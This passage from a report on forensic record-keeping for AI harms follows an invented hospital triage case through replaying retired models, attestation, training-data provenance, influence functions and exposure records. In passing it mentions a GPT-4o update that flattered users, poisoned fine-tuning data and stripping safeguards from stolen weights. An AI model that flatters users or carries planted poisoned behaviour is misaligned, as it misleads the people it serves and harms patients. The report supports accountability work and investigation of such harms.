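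### Recording the conditions instead of fixing them

Cankaya's approach suits latent harm better, because the provider can keep its fast kernels and record the conditions they ran under. In tests with unmodified software, repeated runs matched bit for bit when the chip type, software versions, precision, layout and batch size were the same. Two chips of the same type gave identical results even when different cloud companies owned them. The number and shape of the other requests in a batch affected the results, but their content never did. A hospital would therefore need to log one extra whole number per step, or a few more on servers that mix reading inputs with writing answers. It would not need to log any details of other patients.

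Some compressed models were an exception because their kernels added numbers in whatever order the cores finished. In one case, switching to another kernel for the same compressed weights removed the problem.

Cankaya also used a program on an ordinary processor to imitate the rounding of several NVIDIA chips, in case the original chips are gone. For one of the two main blocks in each layer of a small model, every intermediate value matched those from four types of chip, and Cankaya then checked a full pass through the model. The program depends on tables that Cankaya made by feeding certain chip functions every possible input, so someone has to take these measurements while working chips still exist. It does not yet handle chips from other makers or the "mixture-of-experts" design that most leading models use, though Cankaya expects both to be possible.

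A provider that can't keep everything could use Cankaya's measurements to decide what to keep first. Numerical precision affected the results most, followed by the software for the attention step, in which the model relates words to one another, and then the chip type. Batch size and layout across chips had less effect.

### Many runs in place of one

Investigators who cannot reproduce an output exactly can still run the preserved system many times and count how often each ranking comes up. Suppose the unchanged 2029 system gives a patient the low ranking "standard" in 920 of 1,000 runs, but in only 310 of 1,000 after they remove the suspect entry. The entry raises the chance of a low ranking from 31 to 92 percent. If it never moves a patient up the queue, about two-thirds of the low rankings would not have happened without it, since (0.92 − 0.31) / 0.92 = 0.66. This is a probability for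 the patient's details, and investigators cannot use it to establish whether the entry caused the ranking at the 2029 visit.

Before comparing the two versions, investigators should compare two sets of runs with nothing changed between them. Mahale would not report any effect smaller than the variation between unchanged replays. Investigators also need enough runs to catch rare answers. An answer that appears eight times in 1,000 runs, as "New York City" did, would need about 373 runs for a 95 percent chance of appearing at least once.

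A similar method can test whether the preserved copy is the right one. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) feeds a recorded answer back into a trusted copy of the model and checks, token by token, whether the copy produces the same token with the same random seed. More than 98 percent of tokens match when the copy is right, despite the rounding. With 300 tokens, the method could distinguish almost perfectly between a model and a heavily compressed version of it. Smaller changes were harder to detect when the original run and the check used different chips. A triage ranking might be only a dozen tokens long, so investigators would have to pool 25 or more visits to reach 300.

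### When the name stays the same

Investigators also need to know which version to replay. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users, then withdrew it within four days. Both the update and the version that replaced it kept the same public name. Ristea and Mavroudis give a second example from the end of that year, when xAI's model Grok was reported to be able to produce sexualised images of minors. Regulators in Europe and the United States responded, but it remains unclear which version produced the images and which one xAI released to fix the problem.

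Some providers give dated names to model versions that are supposed to stay fixed. To test them, Ristea and Mavroudis sent OpenAI's service the same prompt with the same settings 69,600 times between March and May 2026, under six model names, four of them dated. Each answer came with a "system fingerprint", a code that OpenAI described as identifying the configuration behind it. The number of different codes per name ranged from 37 to 223, and no code accounted for more than 18.8 percent of the answers under any name.

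This is limited evidence that the models changed, because OpenAI has not published exactly what the code covers, and a new code could reflect a different machine running the same weights. It does show that a hospital that had saved only the dated model name could not tell which configuration had ranked a patient. OpenAI has since marked the code as deprecated, and its newer programming interface omits it.

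### Proving which version ran

Dehghantanha and Homayoun list version attestation among the tools that AI investigators still lack. It would provide verifiable, time-stamped proof that a given output came from a given model version, configuration and retrieval store state.

The most developed method relies on trusted hardware, a sealed area of a processor whose contents even the machine's operator cannot alter unnoticed. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains that when the sealed area starts up, the processor hashes the software inside it and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. In *Attestable Audit* (2026), that software then hashes the weights and adds the result to the signed evidence, so the provider never has to reveal the weights. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026)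 also ties the weights, the inputs and the system prompt to the particular output.

Running a model this way slows it only slightly. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that encrypting traffic between the processor and the AI chip reduces speed by less than 7 percent for a small Llama model and by almost nothing for a larger one. The bigger obstacles are engineering the system, managing the keys and getting the provider to take part.

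| Method | What it verifies | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Signed receipt | The provider vouched for this input and output | The provider may have misstated which model ran |
| Trusted hardware | Known software loaded these weights and produced this output | Relies on the chip maker, and only some chips support it |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A stated calculation produced this output, without revealing the weights | Very slow, and usually proves a simplified version of the arithmetic |
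| Rerun with the recorded seed | The output fits the claimed weights and settings | The checker needs the weights, the full input and the seed |
| Fingerprint of internal values | The text is consistent with the model's calculations | The provider could have written the text some other way |
| Behavioural fingerprint | A service probably still behaves as it did before | Useless after retirement unless someone took one earlier |

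Zero-knowledge proofs were very slow at first but are quickly getting faster. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion weights would take 18 days, plus 23 days of preparation. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) reports that the most efficient known system takes about 71 to 93 times as long as the model needs to read its input. That is still too slow to use for every patient in an emergency department.

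*AEX* (2026) proposes a way to add signed receipts to existing services. *FlashProve-Next* dismisses such receipts because they come from the party under suspicion. That objection is fair for an ordinary customer, who can't check them, but a court in 2040 might order the provider to hand over its weights. If each ranking in 2029 came with a signed hash of the weights, and the hospital had kept the receipts, a better-behaved model substituted later would not match the hashes. If the provider had lied in 2029, rerunning a large enough sample of the recorded rankings might expose it. Receipts plus preserved weights are probably the cheapest workable combination for tracing latent harm, but the rankings can't be rerun from the hashes if the weights have been deleted.

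### What happens to retired models

Providers retire models because keeping each one available costs money. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model, according to *Anthropic models*, a third-party list. That gives a hospital time to switch models, but it doesn't help investigators who need the retired model years later.

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all publicly released models, and of models in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons included research on past models, users' attachment to them and the possibility that models have interests, but not tracing harm. It also promised to interview each model before retiring it and to keep a record of the interview.

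In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, said these steps went beyond anything he had seen elsewhere. He also relayed the criticism that the promise ends with the company, and suggested arranging for others to take over the weights if it fails. Anthropic partly addresses this criticism in Claude's constitution, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. In the version online in November 2026, Anthropic says it will try to find a way to preserve the weights even if it ceases to exist. The same passage makes an exception for extreme cases, such as a legal duty to delete them.

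A company can keep a model's weights without keeping the model available. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* describes the first full retirement under the new process, in January 2026. Anthropic kept Opus 3 accessible as an exception, but The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* reports no similar promise for later models. The commitments also don't mention the tokenizer, the safety filters or the serving software. If the triage system's base model came from Anthropic, the commitments would preserve it, but keeping the hospital's settings and the triage company's retrieval store would be up to whoever held them.

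### Open weights

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download. They cannot recall the copies, so a popular model is likely to remain available even if its developer closes. If the triage provider built its system on such a model, investigators in 2040 could find a copy and use its hash to confirm that it was the right file. They would still need the provider's own fine-tuned weights for comparison.

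Logs are the weak point of open models. The provider of a hosted model sees every request and can record it, but the developer of an open model doesn't see the requests made to downloaded copies, and whoever runs a copy may keep no records.

Many organisations also use open models through a hosting company, which may compress or modify them to save money. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a test of 31 commercial services offering Llama, in which 11 gave answers statistically incompatible with the published weights. A hospital that relied on such a service could have an exact copy of the published model and still be unable to reproduce the answers its patients had received.

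### The risk of keeping old weights

The main objection to archiving weights is security. Every stored copy can be stolen, and a thief can remove the safeguards by further training and run the model without monitoring. Developers take this threat seriously. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), for example, is about detecting such thefts. Old models may be especially tempting targets if their owners no longer watch them closely.

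A provider could make remote theft of archived weights much harder by encrypting them and storing them on machines with no network connection, or by placing them in escrow with an outside custodian. Investigators could then bring the recorded inputs to the model and take away only the results. These measures do little to stop an insider who has the key, and if the key is lost, the weights can no longer be used as evidence.

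The objection is strongest for the most capable general models, whose misuse could do great damage, and weaker for a small model that only ranks patients. But a triage system built on a leading company's model would also contain that company's weights, and the company might refuse to let a hospital or an outside custodian hold them. It might offer to run the replays itself, but investigators would then depend on a party they were investigating, as the plaintiffs did when OpenAI's engineers erased their search results.

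## Training data and how the model was made

Suppose investigators in 2040 correct the suspect entry and the hospital's threshold, and replay still ranks kidney patients too low. The fault is then probably in the weights. Tests on the weights can reveal what the model gets wrong, but not how it learned the mistake. To find that out, investigators need provenance records of where the training data came from, how people handled it and which earlier model the developer started from.

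Different events could have caused the same fault. Someone may have planted false cases in the fine-tuning data. The data may have been genuine but skewed, for instance because it came from a hospital that sent kidney patients straight to a specialist clinic, so few appeared in its emergency records. The people who labelled past visits may have been following an instruction to judge urgency by visible distress, which early kidney disease seldom causes. Or the provider may have fine-tuned the model again to reduce false alarms, and undone something the model had learned earlier. The provider would be responsible for its own labelling instruction, but it might have a claim against a supplier who sold it data containing planted cases.

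### What to keep

| Record | What investigators can learn from it | Triage example |
|---|---|---|
| Each version of each dataset, with its hash | What the model learned from, and whether the files have changed since | The mislabelled kidney cases themselves |
| Sources, licences and collection dates | Who supplied the data, and on what terms | The hospital that the cases came from |
| Filtering code and a list of what it removed | Whether a gap arose in collection or in cleaning | A rule that dropped visits without blood results |
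| Order of the data, training settings and random seeds | What the model saw at each step, so that someone can repeat the run | The batch that contained the planted cases |
| Human labels and feedback, with the instructions | Whether labellers made mistakes or did as they were told | "Judge by visible distress" |
| Intermediate checkpoints | When the behaviour first appeared | A fault present in the third saved copy but not the second |
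| Evaluation results | What the developer knew before release | Whether anyone tested kidney patients separately |
| Parent of each derived model | Whose training to examine next | The exact version of the base model |

Nobody can rebuild a dataset from its hash, so the provider has to keep the dataset as well as the hash. The date of the hash also matters, because a provider could alter its dataset after a complaint and hash the altered version. *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) recommends entering the hashes in an append-only log before training starts. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point to fingerprinting methods that can support a claim that one model derives from another, which helps if nobody recorded a model's parent.

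### Why a list of web addresses is no substitute

Base models learn largely from the web, and a developer can save a lot of space by keeping only the web addresses and discarding the content. Image datasets are often shared this way. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) explains that the curators of these datasets release addresses and captions without the pictures, and that the owner of an address can later replace or remove the picture.

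One such list is DataComp. By April 2026, a project downloading it had tried 371.8 million links and received a file from 76.1 percent of them, according to *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026). Some of the missing images may still exist, since 6.5 percent of the links refused access, but about as many returned "not found". *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) checked 1,000 failed DataComp links in the Wayback Machine, the largest web archive, and found a record for only 21.3 percent.

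Written web pages survive better. The Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026) re-examined 5.4 million addresses that the Pew Research Center had sampled from 2013 to 2023. About a quarter were dead, but only one in ten was both dead and missing from the Wayback Machine. Training data in general has probably survived less well, because many of the sampled addresses came from Common Crawl, a public web collection whose recent data the Internet Archive had already added to its own.

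The archive also counted a page as alive whenever the server returned the code for success, which is unreliable. For *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, Zhang (2026) fetched thousands of pages with a simple program in October 2026. About a fifth of those that returned the success code lacked the page's main content and held an empty frame, a bot check or an error message instead. Anyone who rebuilt a dataset from its links would collect these pages as if the model had learned from them. Other pages still exist but are closed to crawlers. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) reports that more than 20 percent of the text that FineWeb-Edu, a popular training set, had gathered before 2024 came from domains that by August 2025 blocked Common Crawl from those same pages.

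The share left after eleven years would depend heavily on the kind of site. On German university sites, about 27 percent of addresses turned over each year between 2013 and 2021, according to *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (2026). At that rate, only 3 percent would remain (0.73¹¹ ≈ 0.03). By contrast, 62 percent of the 2013 pages in Pew's sample were still reachable a decade later.

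The triage provider's fine-tuning data would consist mostly of hospital records that were never on the web. If the provider deletes the data, as OpenAI has done with some of its own training data, there may be no other copy.

### Influence functions

If the data has survived, investigators can try to find the examples behind a bad output. This is called training data attribution. The direct method is to remove one example, train the model again and see what changes, which is hopeless with millions of examples. An influence function estimates the result without retraining, by working out how the model's loss on one output would change if one training example had counted for slightly less. The loss is a number that is high when the model finds an answer unlikely. In symbols,

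influence of *z* on *z′* = ∇*L*(*z′*)ᵀ · *H*⁻¹ · ∇*L*(*z*)

Here *z* is the training example and *z′* is the output under investigation. The gradient ∇*L* measures how the loss on each responds to a small change in every weight. The Hessian, *H*, measures how the average loss over all the training data curves as the weights change, and multiplying by its inverse accounts for the other examples' effect on the weights. A positive score means the example made the output more likely.

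As an example, suppose a model has a single weight, θ, which is the urgency score it gives every kidney patient, and its five training cases are labelled 8, 8, 8, 8 and 3. The loss on a case is half the squared difference between θ and the label, so training settles on the average, 7. For a new patient whose correct score is 8, the gradient is 7 − 8 = −1. For the case labelled 3 it is 7 − 3 = 4, and *H* is 1. The influence is therefore −4, and dividing by the five cases gives a predicted change in loss of −0.8 if the case labelled 3 is removed. The negative sign is right, since without that case the model would give the correct score of 8. But the loss was only 0.5, so it can't fall by 0.8. The prediction is too large because the formula is built for small changes, and the removed case was a fifth of the data.

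The formula is harder to apply to large models. It holds only if training has reached a point of lowest loss, which rarely happens, and *H* is too big to compute for billions of weights, so every practical method approximates *H*.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested three approximations on small models in *Under the Influence*, using cases where they could check the answer. They trained each model twice, once with and once without the sentences that carried a certain grammatical pattern or fact, and kept the questions that only the model trained with those sentences got right. Then they looked at the ten sentences that each approximation ranked highest for favouring the right answer over a wrong one. Up to 86 percent of these sentences contained the relevant pattern when it was the easiest one, but at most 35 percent contained the relevant fact.

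Many of the other sentences were related to the question. For example, when a model trained on Wikipedia answered a question about Paris and France, a typical high-ranking sentence mentioned only one of them. These sentences may well have influenced the answer, but they would hinder an investigator looking for one poisoned record. Results on larger models are no better. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a test on models with 7 and 35 billion weights, in which documents supporting a fact appeared among the 500 most influential in only 30 to 55 percent of cases.

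Harms look easier to trace to fine-tuning data, because there is much less of it. In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran several tracing methods on models with up to 110 billion weights, using four high-end chips, though each run scored only 512 short passages. To check accuracy, they retrained models of up to 7 billion weights, leaving out one passage at a time, for 50 passages. On the smallest model, the best method's scores had a rank correlation of 0.845 with the real effects of removing each passage, where 1 would be perfect. That method follows the model through its training updates, which is a good reason to keep the data order and the state of the run as well as the final weights.

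Checking attribution by retraining takes a lot of computing time, even for small models. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used about 5,700 hours of chip time on it in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*. They found that removing the sentences with the highest attribution scores reduced the model's performance more than removing the same number at random, so the scores do carry information about causes.

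However, the scores are only indications, and a low score does not prove that an example played no part in the harm. If 2,000 similar cases all have the wrong label, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so each may look harmless. A skewed sample is even harder to trace, because no method can score patients who were never in the data. Investigators would have to compare the dataset with the source hospital's full records or with the list of what the filter removed.

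Attribution methods can also disagree. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim, so a court should want to see results from more than one. Sindlinger and colleagues list "unwarranted blame" among the risks of relying on influence scores.

### Matching text instead

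*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) searches the training data for the model's exact words, without calculating influence. To find the longest matching passages, it uses an index that sorts the text from every possible starting point into alphabetical order, like a dictionary. It searches 4.6 trillion tokens in about 4.5 seconds. The search is possible because the developer of the OLMo models kept and published all of their training data.

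The paper warns against treating a match as a cause. Matching would also reveal little about a triage ranking of "standard", since that word appears in countless documents. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on a model's moral judgments and found 86 percent of the matched text in the model's reasoning and about 1 percent in the decision. Small edits can also hide a source. In *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), OLMoTrace did badly on longer passages of code once the names in them had changed. Matching would be most useful if the triage model had written an explanation that repeated a distinctive sentence from a planted document.

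### Checking that the stated data produced the model

All of this depends on the provider handing over the data it really used. For a small fine-tune, the simplest check may be to repeat the training from the same parent model, with the same settings and the same data in the same order, and compare the weights. Repeating a base model's training would cost far too much, so researchers have looked for cheaper checks.

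In proof-of-learning, an early method, the developer saves checkpoints and the data used between them, and a verifier reruns parts of the training. According to *SciCheck* (2026), later work found that a dishonest developer could forge a log that passes this check using less computation than honest training. Statistical checks look for signs that the model has recently seen particular data. Liu and Sharma (2026) argue in *Training Witnesses* that these checks can miss undeclared data added to the declared data, which is how someone might poison a model.

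Zero-knowledge proofs could give much stronger guarantees without exposing the data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes ZkAudit, in which the provider commits to its data and weights, proves that the weights came from training on that data, and later answers auditors' questions about the data. An auditor could find out how many kidney patients had a low label without seeing any patient's record. *ZKPROV* (2025) aims only to prove that a model is tied to an approved dataset, not how it was trained. Speed is the main obstacle to proving a whole training run. Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes just under a second for each update of a model with 10 million weights, and large models have thousands of times as many.

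Liu and Sharma's system takes a quick fingerprint of the weights at every update and reruns about 1 percent of the updates as a check. On a model with 2 billion weights, it slowed training by at most 19 percent. In tests, it almost always caught data that someone had swapped, added or removed in amounts large enough to poison a model. Nobody has shown that it works on the largest models, and the practical version depends on the developer being unable to tamper with a disguised program that runs alongside the training. The system also has to run during training, so nobody could apply it in 2040 to a model trained without it in 2029. A valid certificate would show only which data went in, not whether the labels were correct.

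### What the EU's public summary covers

EU law requires developers of general-purpose models, which usually serve as base models, to publish a summary of their training content. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers of older ones have until 2 August 2027, according to datos.gob.es (2025), the Spanish government's open-data portal. The law is partly meant to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights, and the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls the summary form a "common minimal baseline".

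The European Commission's form has fields for the developer, the model, the types of data and their overall size. It covers the main web domains that were scraped, but not the individual pages. It also has a version number and links to earlier summaries, which would help investigators find out what a developer had declared in 2029, if the links still work. But the summary contains no dataset hashes, data order, checkpoints or copy of the data. It could show investigators that a base model was probably trained on medical websites, but not which pages were used or what information they contained about kidney disease.

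The triage provider has a separate duty because its system is high-risk. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) summarises Article 10 of the AI Act as requiring datasets to be relevant, representative, and as complete and free of errors as possible. A provider that takes this duty seriously will produce many of the records in the table above. However, the ten-year rule covers documents about the data, not the data itself.

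### Separating the provider's data from the base model

Investigators can learn more by repeating the provider's fine-tuning and changing one thing at a time than by comparing the base model with the fine-tuned one. A base model that has never learned to rank patients may give answers too erratic to compare. When repeating the fine-tuning, investigators could correct the labels of the kidney patients, or use the original labels on a different base model. The table gives invented results for 1,000 test patients who should all rank as urgent.

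| Fine-tuning run | Patients ranked too low if the fault is in the provider's data | Patients ranked too low if the fault is in the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Original base model, original data | 420 | 420 |
| Original base model, corrected data | 60 | 400 |
| Different base model, original data | 410 | 70 |

If both changes reduced the number substantially, the two ingredients would have produced the fault together. Investigators should repeat each run several times, because chance in training can change the result.

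For this they need the base model's weights and exact version, the provider's dataset with its labels, and the settings of the original run. They can establish which company's work the fault came from without the base model's training data, which only its developer is likely to have. They would need that data to find out why the base model was faulty. The provider could still share the blame for a faulty base model if its evaluation results show that it never tested the system on kidney patients, or that it did and released the system anyway.

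If the original base model is gone, investigators can still fine-tune a different one on the provider's data. If the fault reappears, then disappears when they correct the labels, they have strong evidence that the data caused it. If it doesn't reappear, they cannot tell whether the original model caused the fault or the new one is less affected by bad labels.

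## Deployment records: which version affected whom

All the tests so far start with a system that investigators already suspect. In the triage case, the researchers of 2040 start with a patient registry, which lists illnesses and treatments but not the software that hospitals used. To connect the illnesses with the 2029 version, they need an exposure record, which lists the people a system affected, the version involved and the dates. It links people to a version much as a batch number links a dose of a drug to its production run.

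### What the record contains

An exposure record can be short because it leaves out the prompts, the retrieved passages and the model's reasoning. For the triage system, it might look like this.

| Entry | Triage example | Use in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| System and exact version | Release 4.2, with the build of its base model | Separates the patients it ranked from everyone else |
| Site and dates | Main emergency department, 3 March to 18 November 2029 | Identifies earlier and later patients for comparison |
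| Configuration | Threshold of 0.70 | Reveals whether this hospital's setting was unusual |
| Updates | New retrieval documents on 9 June | Lets researchers compare patients before and after the change |
| Ranking and any human override | "Standard", which a nurse changed to "urgent" | Establishes whether the ranking took effect |
| Known faults | A nurse's complaint about a low ranking | Establishes what the hospital and provider knew, and when |
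| Person or pseudonym | A code that the hospital can match to a patient | Lets the hospital find and warn the patient |

Without the last entry, a hospital could have to wait for harmed patients to come forward, as DUO, the Dutch student-finance agency, must with the victims of its earliest checks.

Others have proposed parts of this list. In a US National Telecommunications and Information Administration consultation on AI accountability, one respondent wanted deployers to record what they deployed, what had changed since development and what problems they met, according to the agency's *AI System Documentation* (2024). Ezell and colleagues propose that developers keep a change log for each model version, covering new training data, new training methods and changes to the surrounding software.

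Overrides matter because a low ranking delays a patient only if staff act on it. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a Stanford brief on a related problem, which is that injured patients cannot tell whether a clinician breached a duty or the AI system malfunctioned. A record of who changed which ranking would help them tell the difference. Researchers should still run their comparison both with and without the patients whose rankings were overridden, because nurses are most likely to override rankings for those who look sickest.

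### Harm that appears only in the numbers

Suppose several hospitals used the 2029 version to rank 5,000 patients with early kidney disease. By 2040, 40 of them have kidney failure, compared with 16 of 5,000 similar patients whom the version never ranked. Some people with early kidney disease develop kidney failure however quickly a hospital sees them, so someone reading a complete log of any one of the 40 visits might see only bad luck. Researchers can detect the excess only by counting everyone, including the 4,960 ranked patients who did not develop kidney failure and whose logs nobody would have thought to save.

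The relative risk is the risk among exposed people divided by the risk among unexposed people:

(40 / 5,000) ÷ (16 / 5,000) = 0.8% ÷ 0.32% = 2.5

Without the system, the exposed group would have had about 16 cases, so 24 of its 40 are extra. The share of exposed cases attributable to the system is therefore

1 − 1/2.5 = 60%

Civil courts in Britain and the United States generally ask whether the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. Evidence that an exposure accounts for more than 50 percent of cases among exposed patients, which corresponds to a relative risk above 2, can help a patient meet that standard.

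Now suppose the hospitals have lost their version records, and the researchers have to work out from invoices and old emails which patients the version ranked. They misclassify 30 percent of the patients it ranked and 30 percent of those it didn't.

| Researchers' grouping | Truly exposed | Truly unexposed | Total cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Exposed" | 3,500 patients, 28 cases | 1,500 patients, 4.8 cases | 32.8 |
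| "Unexposed" | 1,500 patients, 12 cases | 3,500 patients, 11.2 cases | 23.2 |

The relative risk now appears to be 32.8 ÷ 23.2, or about 1.41, and the share falls to about 29 percent, even though the patients and the system are the same. Misplacing only one patient in nine would lower the share to 50 percent. The evidence that the system did any harm also weakens. The 95 percent confidence interval, a range of relative risks reasonably compatible with the data, is about 1.4 to 4.5 with the correct groups and about 0.8 to 2.4 with the mixed groups. The second range includes 1, which means no effect.

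Errors that only count exposed people as unexposed distort results less, but still enough to matter. *Quantification of missing prescriptions in commercial claims databases* calculates that if a database counts 20 percent of a drug's users as non-users, a true relative risk of 2 appears as 1.7. If the hospitals lost the records of 30 percent of the exposed patients and the researchers counted those patients as unexposed, the relative risk would appear to be 1.86, and the share of exposed patients' harms attributable to the exposure would appear to be 46 percent.

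These examples assume that the errors are equally common among sick and healthy patients. Such errors usually make an effect look smaller, according to the European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies*. Errors that depend on who fell ill can distort the result in either direction. If the story reached the news in 2040, patients with kidney failure might search their papers for proof that the system had ranked them, while healthy patients would not. The sick would then be over-represented in the exposed group, which is a good reason to rely on a record from 2029.

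Record errors have the opposite effect when researchers know only what proportion of each hospital's patients the version ranked. *Bias magnification in ecologic studies* explains that errors unrelated to illness exaggerate an effect when researchers compare groups instead of individuals. Suppose the version ranked 80 percent of kidney patients at one hospital and 20 percent at another, but a tenth of the ranked patients are recorded as unranked, and a tenth of the unranked patients as ranked. The recorded proportions will be 74 and 26 percent. This smaller difference in exposure must account for the same difference in illness, so the apparent relative risk rises from 2.5 to about 3.3. The provider could fairly challenge that figure in court.

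### From the group to one patient

Epidemiologists object to treating the 60 percent as the probability that the system caused a particular patient's kidney failure. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* calls this kind of inference a "common fallacy". Courts also count something as a cause if it only made the harm happen sooner, and the calculation can miss those cases.

*Years of Life Lost due to exposure* gives an example with two people. One would die during the study with or without exposure to a hazard, but would die earlier if exposed. The other survives either way. There is one death with the exposure and one without it, so the relative risk is 1 and the calculated share is zero, even though the exposure hastened the only death. In the triage case, the delays might have brought kidney failure forward by several years for the 16 patients who would have developed it anyway. If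 so, the system contributed to all 40 cases, not 24.

For this reason, the share should be read as a minimum. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean Supreme Court decision about smoking and lung cancer, takes that view. It accepts that a relative risk above 2 puts the probability of causation above 50 percent if the claimant is typical of the people studied and no other evidence suggests otherwise. But a relative risk below 2 does not disprove causation. A patient whose hospital had lost its records and who could show only 29 percent might still win with other evidence, such as a full log proving that the low ranking kept her waiting for nine hours.

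### Thirty years of workplace records

One respondent to the NTIA consultation proposed keeping AI documentation for three years after a system goes out of use, and another proposed at least seven. If the hospitals stopped using the triage system at the end of 2030, both periods would end before anyone noticed the harm.

American employers must keep exposure records for at least 30 years if their staff work with toxic substances or harmful physical agents, such as noise and radiation. OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, sets this rule in *Access to employee exposure and medical records*. The period is long because symptoms often appear only many years after exposure, according to J. J. Keller's compliance guide *Medical and Exposure Records*.

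An exposure record under this rule can be a measurement of a substance in the air or in a worker's blood, or a safety sheet for a hazardous material. If the employer has none of these, an inventory of what the substance was, and where and when people used it, counts. Employers may discard laboratory worksheets after one year if they keep the results, the methods and a summary of the background data for the full 30 years. They may discard safety sheets if they keep a note of the substance, the place and the dates. A hospital could similarly delete its full AI logs early and keep the short exposure record, but it would lose much of the evidence needed to tell the four possible faults apart.

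Workers have a right to see these records and get a free copy. If nobody measured a worker's own exposure, she can see the records of colleagues in similar jobs. An employer may remove certain trade secrets, but if the deletions make it hard to tell where or when the exposure happened, the employer must supply that information in another form. An AI triage provider could accept the same terms, since it can disclose which version a hospital used, and when, without revealing its prompts or weights.

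The rule is weakest when a firm closes. The employer must transfer its records to any successor, which must then keep them. If there is no successor, the employer only has to tell affected current employees about their right of access, at least three months before it closes. It does not have to tell former employees, some of whom may soon fall ill, or give the records to a public body. A bankrupt triage provider could leave the same gap, so each hospital needs its own copy of the exposure record.

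### The Post Office's Horizon system

The harm done by Horizon, a non-AI accounting system that Fujitsu ran for the British Post Office, took about two decades to come out. Subpostmasters, who run local branches, entered their sales in it. When it showed a shortfall, the Post Office required them to repay the money and prosecuted many of them. In February 2006 a Fujitsu employee wrote that one bug had "been around for years". The High Court did not find that the system had contained numerous bugs until December 2019, in *Bates v Post Office*.

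Fujitsu's 1999 contract required it to record all transactions and events in an audit trail that nobody could alter or delete, and the court called this data the best available evidence of what had happened in Horizon. Patterson (2023) told the public inquiry in *Third Corporate Statement of Fujitsu Services Limited* that the company kept the data for 18 months at first, and for seven years from January 2004. Fujitsu and the Post Office suspended deletion in June 2014, but by then all data from before about June 2007 was gone. Browell (2022), in *Horizon Audit San*, an email exchange between the two companies, dates the earliest surviving data to October 2007.

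The inquiry encountered this gap when it asked for the original log behind a spreadsheet of transactions from 2 February 2004. The Post Office had given the spreadsheet to Lee Castleton, a subpostmaster it was suing. Fujitsu could not find the log. It found a CD of data from his branch, but it covered only 12 March to 2 April that year.

Access was difficult even while the data existed, because Fujitsu held the archive and the Post Office had to request extracts. By 2024 the Post Office could see the latest 12 months of data through its own systems, according to *Process of making ARQ request to Fujitsu* (2024), a letter from its lawyers. Older data typically took two to six weeks to arrive. The contract included 720 requests a year, and each extra request cost £225. The court found some signs that earlier charges had discouraged the Post Office from asking, but held that the charges did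 not justify its failure to consult the data in serious disputes.

The Post Office often relied on separate management reports instead of the audit data. In October 2012, these reports indicated that the subpostmaster at Lepton had reversed a customer's £76.09 phone bill payment. The subpostmaster paid the money but brought in a forensic accountant. A Fujitsu engineer checked the audit data and found that the subpostmaster had not reversed the payment.

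In June 2010, Fujitsu also found duplicate transactions in about a third of the extracts it had produced since an upgrade, including some related to two court cases. According to Browell, it routinely deleted its copies once the Post Office had confirmed receipt. Patterson could not confirm that the extracts alone would have let a subpostmaster tell whether Horizon was working correctly. His evidence is one company's account, which a team from Fujitsu and its lawyers helped compile, and he warned that its list of faults might be incomplete. The inquiry has yet to settle some of these matters. Williams (2026) wrote in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* in July that he was still some months from completing the last five volumes of his report.

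The subpostmasters' expert witness found many of the bugs through Fujitsu's support tickets and its log of known errors. If Fujitsu had also recorded and shared which software releases contained each fault and which branches were running those releases, subpostmasters could have checked whether a known fault might have affected their branches.

### Records split along the supply chain

Subpostmasters depended on Fujitsu to keep the evidence and on the Post Office to request it. In the triage case, at least three organisations would hold parts of the record.

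| Organisation | What it can record | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the base model, if it hosts the model | Which build answered each request, and what changed between builds | Which patient the request concerned, and what happened to them |
| Triage provider | Its fine-tuning, retrieval store, updates and customers | Unannounced changes to a hosted base model; nurses' overrides |
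| Hospital | Patients, threshold, overrides and outcomes | The components behind the provider's version number |

NTIA reports two proposals that would help. A group including music-industry bodies wanted the documentation to name who is responsible for the base model, the fine-tuning and the deployment. Stanford researchers wanted the US government to track the supply chain of base models, much as a software bill of materials lists a program's components.

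Neither proposal would link a patient to a particular combination of components, but a shared release code could. The provider would assign a new code whenever the base-model build, fine-tuned weights, system prompt or retrieval store changed, and the hospital would store the code beside each patient's ranking. Unlike Mahale's shared visit number, which matches different companies' entries about one patient, the release code would identify all the patients ranked by the same combination. The provider could look up the code without learning any patient's name. The developer of a hosted base model would have to report every change, because the dated model names that Ristea and Mavroudis tested did not reliably identify one configuration.

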